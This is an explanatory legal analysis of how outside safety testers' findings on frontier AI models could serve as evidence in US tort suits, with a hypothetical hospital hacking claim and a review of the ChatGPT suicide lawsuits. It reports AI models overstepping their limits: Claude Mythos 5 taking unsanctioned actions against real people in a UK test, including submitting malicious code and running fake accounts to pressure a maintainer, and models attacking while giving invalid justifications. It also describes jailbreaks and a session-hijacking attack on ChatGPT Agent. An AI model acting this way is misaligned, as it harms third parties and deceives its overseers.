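# Legal liability from external test findings on AI models

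## What external testers write down and what an injured person must prove

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, let outsiders test those models for hazards. The testers record, for example, whether a model will help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people who run it. If the model later injures someone who then sues the developer, the testers' record may help prove that the developer knew of the hazard and released the model anyway. It may also help the developer prove that it looked for hazards and fixed those it found.

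Most of these developers are American, and the law that matters most to them here is the tort law of the fifty states, the rules under which people sue for injuries. These rules are broadly the same across states but differ in detail, and English law is similar.

### Who tests, and what a test leaves behind

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known private testers in late 2026. METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named both, along with Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors who would work inside the company. Apollo's team of six has four months there, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's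 own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

METR sometimes evaluates a model after release without the developer's help, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Such a test may leave no correspondence with the developer, in which case a plaintiff would need other proof that someone at the company read the result.

Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis, as it explained in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its American counterpart is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST announced the unit's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The unit, then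 called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's page on the unit, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so anyone searching for its records will find all three names.

By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also has a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing models before deployment, as Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its stated focus is cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so its work is of limited use to many plaintiffs. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, will probably find nothing relevant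 in its files.

A single test can produce many records. The raw logs contain the tester's prompts, the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning traces. The tester also sends messages to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes meetings with UK AISI roughly once a week from May 2025, while the institute tried to get around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In a separate exercise, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a hijacking attack on the model, CAISI could take over the session about half the time. It reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The date of such a report is useful to a lawyer because the company can hardly deny knowing about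 the problem from then on.

A plaintiff's lawyer would want a tester's drafts and private reports as well as its public report, because the versions can differ. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and they received a courtesy draft of the public report a week before it was due out. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged, however, that some colourful supporting detail had been lost, and that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

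The last layer is the developer's own account, published in a system card that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and the tests behind its release. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it regularly includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards. It is awkward for a developer to disown a summary it wrote itself.

All these records are weaker as evidence because testers often work on a version of the model that the public never gets. OpenAI gave UK AISI variants with some guardrails removed and switched off certain protections during the tests, which is a sensible way to find flaws quickly. But in court, the developer can argue that the finding concerns a different system from the one that hurt the plaintiff.

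### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Lawyers usually divide the claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

*Duty* is seldom hard to prove. Everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this already covers frontier developers. However, Choi (2024) acknowledges in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom nobody could have had in mind when the developer released a free service to the public.

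*Breach* means falling short of what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same position. The standard is objective. As Choi explains, a developer is not excused by ignorance of a commonly used technique, or by following industry practice if the whole industry is too lax. But reasonable care does not require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

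California judges read standard instructions to jurors before they deliberate. *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, published by the Judicial Council of California, tells jurors to weigh what the maker "knew or should have known" about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. *Actual knowledge* is what the developer in fact knew. *Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats the developer as knowing because reasonable care or testing would have revealed it. Either kind satisfies the instruction. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so an email to one safety researcher may be enough for actual knowledge. A written finding can also give the jury figures to weigh, such as a 50% success rate for an attack and a one-day repair time.

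To prove *causation*, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of that conduct. A test report helps mainly with the second part. If a tester described the same misuse that later occurred, the developer will struggle to call it unforeseeable. The report helps much less with the first part. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login was stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one.

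*Damage* means an actual injury, typically to body or property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. Risky conduct that hurts nobody can't support a negligence claim, even if the test report is alarming.

Carelessness is usually not enough for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish especially blameworthy conduct. In many states the plaintiff must show something like conscious disregard of a danger, so what the company actually knew matters far more than what it should have known.

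### Defective products

Product liability is a seller's liability for harm from a defective product. It appeals to plaintiffs because parts of it are strict, meaning that they can win without proving carelessness. It applies only to "products", and van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that most courts would not count software as one unless it came inside a physical object. They wrote before judges had ruled in the suits over chatbots.

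The law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Manufacturing defects, where one item is made differently from the rest, matter little for a model whose copies are identical.

California has two tests for *design defects*, which the California Supreme Court restated in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Under the first, the jury asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the second, it asks whether the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. Strict liability makes the maker's knowledge irrelevant under the consumer test. In *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the Judicial Council of California asks how safely the product performed, regardless of the maker's state of mind. A test report can still help prove the flaw itself. Some other states have rules closer to negligence, under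 which what the maker could foresee matters again.

*Failure to warn* is different, and *Anderson* is the leading California case on why. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued asbestos manufacturers over his lung disease. The manufacturers wanted to defend themselves with evidence that nobody at the time could have known of the risk. Anderson argued that allowing this evidence would bring negligence into strict liability. The court sided with the manufacturers. It held that a plaintiff must show the manufacturer had actual or constructive knowledge of the risk, since otherwise the manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use.

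The claim is still strict in that the maker's reasons for not warning do not matter. A seller is not liable in negligence if a prudent seller would also have given no warning, but this is no defense in strict liability, where the jury decides whether the risk was known or knowable, whether the warning was adequate and whether the lack of an adequate warning caused the harm. The Judicial Council of California, in *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), measures "knowable" by the scientific knowledge generally accepted when the product was made or sold. It also quotes an earlier decision in which the court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the field, regardless of what they actually knew.

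A finding that arrives after release cannot prove what the developer knew on release day, but it can support a claim that the developer failed to act afterward. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a maker that learns of a danger after the sale may be liable for failing to recall or repair the product. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a recall may require only an update, so the burden of acting will often look small.

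### How a finding reaches the plaintiff

Published findings are the easiest for an injured person to use. In September 2026 UK AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. Anyone can quote such a finding in the document that opens a lawsuit. This helps a lot in the United States, where a judge may dismiss a case that lacks specific factual allegations before the plaintiff has seen any internal files. Publication also makes it harder for other developers to claim that they could not have known about the hazard.

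Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to produce documents and testify. It reaches unpublished logs, drafts and emails, and a plaintiff can subpoena the tester as well as the developer. A confidentiality agreement does not prevent this. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let the recipient of confidential information disclose it when a law or court order requires, if the recipient tries to limit the disclosure and lets the other party take part in the proceeding. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications made to obtain legal advice out of evidence, and work-product protection shields documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and companies and plaintiffs dispute whether either covers technical reports that lawyers commissioned.

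A public-records request is a demand for government documents under a freedom-of-information law. A journalist or an injured user can make one without suing anyone. The request can cover records held by CAISI or UK AISI, subject to exemptions for things like trade secrets, but not METR's or Apollo's own files. Governments do not always publish even their testing rules. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had finalised its framework in August 2026 without releasing it.

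### The developer's dilemma

Suppose two companies release models with the same dangerous flaw. The first invited an external tester, who described the flaw in an email a month before release, but the company released the model unchanged. The second never tested its model. Each model then injures someone.

The plaintiff has written proof of the first company's actual knowledge and may have a case for punitive damages. To show that the second company had constructive knowledge, the plaintiff needs expert testimony that a careful developer would have run this kind of test and that the test would have exposed the flaw. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duty of the supplier; warning* (2025) states that a supplier has no duty to warn of an unknown risk unless ordinary care would have revealed it, so ignorance alone does not protect the second company from a negligence claim. Courts also tend to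 treat departures from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so the second company's position gets worse as testing becomes normal.

How much worse off the first company is depends on the flaw. If experts already know that models of this type fail in this way, both companies are exposed to liability and the email adds little to the plaintiff's case, except on punitive damages. If the flaw is peculiar to one model, generally accepted science may not help the plaintiff, and the email may be the only proof that the risk was known. An unpublished finding is therefore most dangerous to a company when the flaw is peculiar to its model, which is also when outside testing is most useful.

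A third option is to test and then repair, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which gives the company a record of reasonable care. But some flaws cannot be fixed within a day, and a company lawyer deciding how deep a test should go cannot know beforehand whether it will find one of these.

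## A claim built on a government test report

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. If a criminal later used the model to hack a hospital, a lawyer for the victims would probably cite this report first. The report would help them less than its main finding suggests, because OpenAI had already published much of what it proves about the company's knowledge, and the institute tested the model without the public version's safeguards.

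### The test and an invented attack

The simulated network, called Zero Energy, imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute had left a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the results of each run. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median computing cost of about $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. Both Astra models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses about the network. The institute had not seen this in its test networks before.

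OpenAI knew before December that its models were good at this. It rates their dangerous abilities on a scale called the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical". A model can reach that level, as OpenAI defined it, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The company could not rule out that Astra would qualify, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, places the GPT-6.2 models at the same level, according to Thesis9.

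The hospital case that follows is invented. In spring 2027, a criminal uses GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the network of a California hospital and lock its records. The emergency department turns ambulances away for two days. A stroke patient reaches another hospital too late for the treatment she needed, never recovers her speech, and sues OpenAI.

### Duty and damage

The patient is a better plaintiff than the hospital because she has a bodily injury, while most of the hospital's losses are financial, such as cancelled operations and consultants' fees. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover financial losses after a leaking gas well drove away their customers without damaging their property. The hospital might still claim for equipment that the attacker ruined.

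OpenAI could argue that it owed no duty to a stranger who had never used its products, which is the problem Choi raised about distant victims. The patient would also face the rule that California law does not usually oblige anyone to protect strangers from criminals. The relevant exception covers defendants whose own conduct increased the danger, and she would argue that releasing the model did so. The institute's report supports her on foreseeability, because the institute simulated an attack on an organisation's network, and people who depend on such a network are the obvious victims.

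### Breach and the Learned Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant who leaves out the precaution is careless if:

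B < P × L

California jurors do not get this formula, but the standard instruction described earlier has them weigh the same things.

The patient has to name a precaution, such as a system that pauses an account when its activity looks like a network intrusion. Suppose the system would cost $2 million and an attack of this kind would cost everyone it affects $500 million in total, of which the patient's own injury is a small part. Reasonable care requires the system if the expected loss is more than $2 million, which means the chance of an attack must be above 0.4%. At a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $500,000 and the system is not required. If a test finding raises the chance to 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and the system is required.

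A test on a simulated network cannot give P directly, because P depends on several things going wrong in turn. The criminal must get past the safeguards, choose a hospital and then succeed. With invented figures, the calculation might run like this:

| | Chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards and attacks a hospital | Chance that the attack succeeds | P | P × L | Is the $2m system worth its cost? |
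|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | $0.5m | No |
| Break-even | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | $2m | Just balanced |
| After the finding | 2% | 50% | 1% | $5m | Yes |

The Zero Energy result is mainly evidence about the chance of success. Twelve successes in twelve attempts support, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. The rate on a real hospital's network could be much lower or higher. The cost figures are weak evidence about the other column, since more criminals can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs thousands.

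The table also assumes that the $2 million system would stop every such attack. If it stopped only a third of them, it would save about $1.7 million in expected losses after the finding, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. So the patient needs an expert to testify about how well the system works, because the institute's report contains little evidence on that.

The report's timing is also a problem for the claim. P is the probability that a careful developer would have estimated before the attack, using what it knew or should have known, so a finding makes the most difference when it surprises the developer. OpenAI had already called GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability Critical in September, and a careful developer in its position might have been in the bottom row of the table for months. In that case, the institute's report didn't change what care required.

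A finding about its safeguards could still surprise OpenAI. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests. The patient's expert might calculate that if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI would answer that the attempts are not independent, because it watches for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It would add that the figure is for GPT-6 Astra, not the later GPT-6.2 Astra. An external tester's report that GPT-6.2 Astra's deployed safeguards failed in an afternoon would help the patient's case more than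 the whole Zero Energy exercise.

### Causation

She must also prove that the criminal used this model and that the attack would not have happened without it. She could use OpenAI's account logs to prove the first point, if the company kept them and the criminal did not use an untraceable stolen account.

The institute's comparison between models is useful on the second point. OpenAI will suggest that the criminal would have broken in anyway, with an older model or with none. The patient can reply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. But Thesis9 notes the institute's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and the institute has yet to run other companies' models on the same network. Criminals were also breaking into hospitals long before any of these models existed. If this hospital had an unpatched server that an ordinary attacker could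 have entered in an hour, the claim is much weaker.

### Getting the report before the jury

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The institute's report is hearsay if the patient offers it to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks.

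The report is not hearsay if the patient uses it only to prove that OpenAI received a warning. The warning counts as notice even if it later turns out to be wrong. The judge would tell the jurors to consider the report only as evidence of what OpenAI knew. The patient would still have to show when the company learned of the result. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model. The finding may therefore have reached OpenAI before the November launch, and messages between the institute and the company would settle the date.

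Notice alone won't prove that the model was dangerous. To prove that, the patient could use the exception for public records. In civil cases, the Federal Rules of Evidence allow factual findings from an investigation that a public office had legal authority to conduct, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), a case about the crash of a Navy training aircraft, the US Supreme Court held that the exception can cover an investigator's conclusions as well as the facts.

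OpenAI would object that the institute is a research body inside a British ministry and that it held no hearing where the company could question witnesses. The first objection is not decisive, because in *United States v. Grady* (1976) a federal appeals court accepted police records from Northern Ireland as public records, although those were routine lists of weapons rather than a laboratory's evaluation of a commercial product. The institute is also fairly trustworthy, since it has specialist staff and published the faults in its own test.

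California's state courts have a narrower exception, which covers a public employee's record of an "act, condition, or event" made at about the time it happened. The statement that GPT-6.2 Astra got in 12 times out of 12 fits that description reasonably well, but the institute's opinion that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling" on the model's abilities probably does not. The raw logs may be easier to use than the report, because a program generated them and American courts generally treat only statements by people as hearsay. A witness would still have to explain how the test worked. Hearsay is hardly a problem in England, where civil courts admit it and then decide how much weight to give it.

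A developer's published reply to a test report is easier to use as evidence than the report itself. Federal and California courts both allow a party's own statements to be used against it to prove that those statements are true. OpenAI's Critical rating would be admissible on this basis, without any help from the British government.

Anthropic provided another example in October 2026. In July, AI agents in cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 19 such actions in ten of them, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press its maintainer to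 accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes this as a serious incident that caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's first public comment was cautious. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company thought the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe evaluation, a statement of almost no use to a plaintiff. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, acknowledged that in nine of 43 runs the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

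If similar behaviour by Mythos 5 later injured someone, that person could read those lines to a jury. Anthropic could not normally offer its own reassuring passages as proof, because the rule admits a statement only against the party that made it. But it could insist that the jury hear enough of the surrounding text to avoid being misled by the quotation. A company lawyer who thinks only about trials would prefer the August comment to the October assessment, although the assessment is far more useful to anyone trying to make models safer.

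The institute's technical report on the incident could hurt other developers too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A rival that read this would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen such a failure in its own model. The defence could also quote the institute's acknowledgement, reported by The Record, that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had to some degree enabled the incident.

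### Warnings and repairs after release

GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when the institute published its report, so the patient might argue that OpenAI should have warned people afterwards. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, requires a seller to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. A reasonable seller would warn when four conditions are all met: it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify people who are probably unaware of it, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

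The patient would have difficulty with the middle conditions. The buyer was the criminal, and telling him that the model is good at hacking would protect nobody. OpenAI had no list of the people whose hospitals he might attack. It could have alerted hospitals in general, but they had already heard. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience.

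The patient's better argument is that OpenAI should have changed the model. She could make it through California's claim for failure to recall or repair. She could go further and argue that there was no "after the sale", because OpenAI supplied the service anew each time the criminal logged in, months after the institute's report. She could then ask the jury to judge the service as a product released with full knowledge of the finding. Courts have not settled how the old distinction between before and after a sale applies to such a service.

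If OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the hospital attack, the patient generally could not use the change to prove negligence. Federal and California rules exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose so that defendants are not afraid to make them. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that the state's rule does not apply to strict liability claims. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the exclusion does not cover the investigation that led to a repair, so the jury may still see an internal analysis of what went wrong.

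### Punitive damages

Compensatory damages would cover the patient's care and suffering. Punitive damages could multiply the amount the developer owes, and in California it cannot insure against them.

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, the patient must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" standard for the rest of her claim. Malice includes despicable conduct done with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. An email to one safety researcher is therefore not enough unless somebody senior also knew.

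The leading example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and the fuel tank caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that managers knew of cheap fixes and put them off. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

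The appeal court was especially critical of Ford for weighing lives against profits, although the Hand formula seems to call for that comparison. If an OpenAI memo set out the calculation above and concluded that the $2 million system was not worth buying, it might be respectable reasoning about negligence, but it would be very damaging in front of a jury deciding whether to punish the company.

On the public record, the patient's case for punitive damages looks weak. Senior people at OpenAI knew about the model's abilities, since the company announced them. But the company responded by restricting access and adding safeguards, which is hard to describe as disregard. The case would look stronger if a tester had told a vice president that the safeguards did not work and the vice president had launched the model anyway. Even then, the award would be limited. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003),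 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, so compensation of $5 million would usually allow up to about $45 million in punitive damages. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow categories of case, and an ordinary negligence claim over a model would rarely fit one.

### The case for the defence

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the institute tested a version of the model that the criminal did not have. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter restrictions on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted more. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to a smaller group of approved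 security users, whom it continues to monitor.

The patient therefore has to explain how the criminal got the public model to produce the dangerous behaviour. If he used a jailbreak, she needs evidence that a careful developer would have blocked it. If he was one of the approved users, her complaint is about the vetting. The Zero Energy report doesn't help with either.

OpenAI would also argue that the test did not realistically represent a hospital's network. The simulated network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they in effect started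 with a foothold in the network.

How much these points matter depends on what happened at the hospital. If the criminal first tricked an employee into opening a malicious attachment, he too started with a foothold, so the configuration error makes the test more like the real attack. If nobody at the hospital was watching the network that night, the lack of defenders in the test matters less. The patient's lawyer should find out these details before deciding how heavily to rely on the report.

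Under product liability law, OpenAI would say that a capability is not a defect. Security staff pay for a model that can find flaws in a network, and a model that could not would be worse at its job. A jury that weighs risks against benefits has to count the flaws that defenders find and fix with the model's help. The model also may not legally be a product, since Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the Restatement's definition centres on "tangible personal property". The patient would do best to describe the defect as weak safeguards rather than argue that nobody should sell a model this capable.

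OpenAI would also argue that the criminal's decision to attack a hospital was a superseding cause, an intervening act so significant that the law no longer holds the earlier actor responsible. This argument often fails when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars can't escape liability by blaming the thief. The test report weakens this defence because OpenAI and the institute were both testing for the possibility that someone would use the model to break into networks.

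Even if OpenAI loses on that point, it may pay less because the criminal and the hospital share the fault. In California a jury can divide fault among everyone responsible, including people who are not in court. Suppose it assigns 20% to OpenAI, 30% to the hospital for poor security and 50% to the criminal, and sets the patient's damages at $3 million for economic losses and $2 million for suffering. In a negligence case, OpenAI could have to pay all of the economic losses if the others cannot pay, but only 20% of the damages for suffering, for a total of at most $3.4 million.

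### Testing as a defence

OpenAI's last argument is that it acted carefully by having the model tested. It gave a government institute access, accepted the risk of an embarrassing result and strengthened its safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which would give this record formal weight in the case. A jury would hear about the testing and the safeguards even if the court did not adopt that proposal.

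Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that a developer that does standard testing will usually defeat a negligence claim. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that negligence is too weak for the most dangerous systems because a plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution that the developer unreasonably failed to take, and courts are unlikely to ask whether anyone should have built or released the system at all. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution. Weil would instead make developers strictly liable for some of the harm their systems cause, and would allow punitive damages even without malice when a harm came close to a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate.

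An older line of cases is harder on developers. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the manufacturers of asbestos products he had used. The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. It also said a manufacturer has a duty to test its product, with as much research as the danger requires. There was evidence that none of these manufacturers had ever tested the effect of their products on insulation workers.

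The commentary on section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* adopted a similar rule, which treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. This weakens the incentive to stay ignorant, though economists have reasons to doubt that the rule removes that incentive entirely.

Weil's prediction and *Borel* can be reconciled. Weil describes what usually happens when a developer has done the same tests as its competitors. Under *Borel*, doing so is enough only if those tests are thorough enough for the danger, and the plaintiff has to prove that they were not. This is hard to prove for most hazards of frontier models because nobody has run the better test, so the plaintiff's expert has to speculate about what it would have found. Weil's prediction is most convincing for these hazards.

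A published government test can fill that gap. Zero Energy took the institute five months to design, build and secure, and the report describes a practical test as well as its result. The report adds little to a claim against OpenAI, which had already rated its own model Critical. It would add much more to a claim against a competitor that ran only easier tests, released an equally capable model, and then told a court it did not know what the model could do.

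## Lawsuits that allege AI developers knew of the danger

Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT already argue that the company's tests were not hard enough to reveal the danger. They rely mostly on OpenAI's own later test results and on former employees' accounts of how it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Outside testers hardly appear in the most detailed of these complaints.

A complaint contains only allegations. When a developer asks a judge to dismiss one, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. A refusal to dismiss therefore does not establish what the developer knew.

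### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re*, dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge. The combined proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

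The petition covered eight of the twelve suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists five of the eight as being over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect those to join the proceeding.

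*Raine v. OpenAI* was the first of these cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that GPT-4o became his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from telling his mother and gave him practical help. They bring claims for strict product liability and negligence, each over both the design and the lack of warnings, as well as for wrongful death and unfair competition. They are also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally.

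### What the Raines allege about testing

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Raines quote an unnamed employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe: "We basically failed at the process."

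The Raines also criticise the kind of test OpenAI used. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for a newer model, GPT-5, included results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one harmful prompt and recorded one answer, but scored 73.5% when they tested it over several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally relied almost entirely on single-prompt tests. Adam and the model eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day, so the multi-round test is much closer to how he used it.

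The main allegations support different legal claims:

| Allegation | Source the Raines give | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut months of testing to one week | Press reports and employees' remarks | Negligence |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | None | Altman's personal liability; punitive damages |
| GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to 73.5% in longer conversations | GPT-5 system card | Defective design; negligent testing |
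| OpenAI knew that safeguards weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's blog post of 26 August 2025 | Failure to warn |
| OpenAI dropped its rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss suicide | OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines | Defective design; failure to warn |
| OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm | Records of OpenAI's moderation system | Actual knowledge of the danger to Adam |

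The best-known allegation, about the one-week testing schedule, is weaker evidence of OpenAI's knowledge than it looks because it does not identify anything the testers found. In addition, several of the people the Raines quote were working on other hazards. The preparedness team, whose members reportedly called the process "squeezed", evaluates catastrophic risks. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", co-led a team working on AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm to humanity. OpenAI can argue that another month of that work would have revealed nothing about suicidal teenagers. The red teaming that Altman allegedly refused was broader, so the families need to find out what its testers planned to try.

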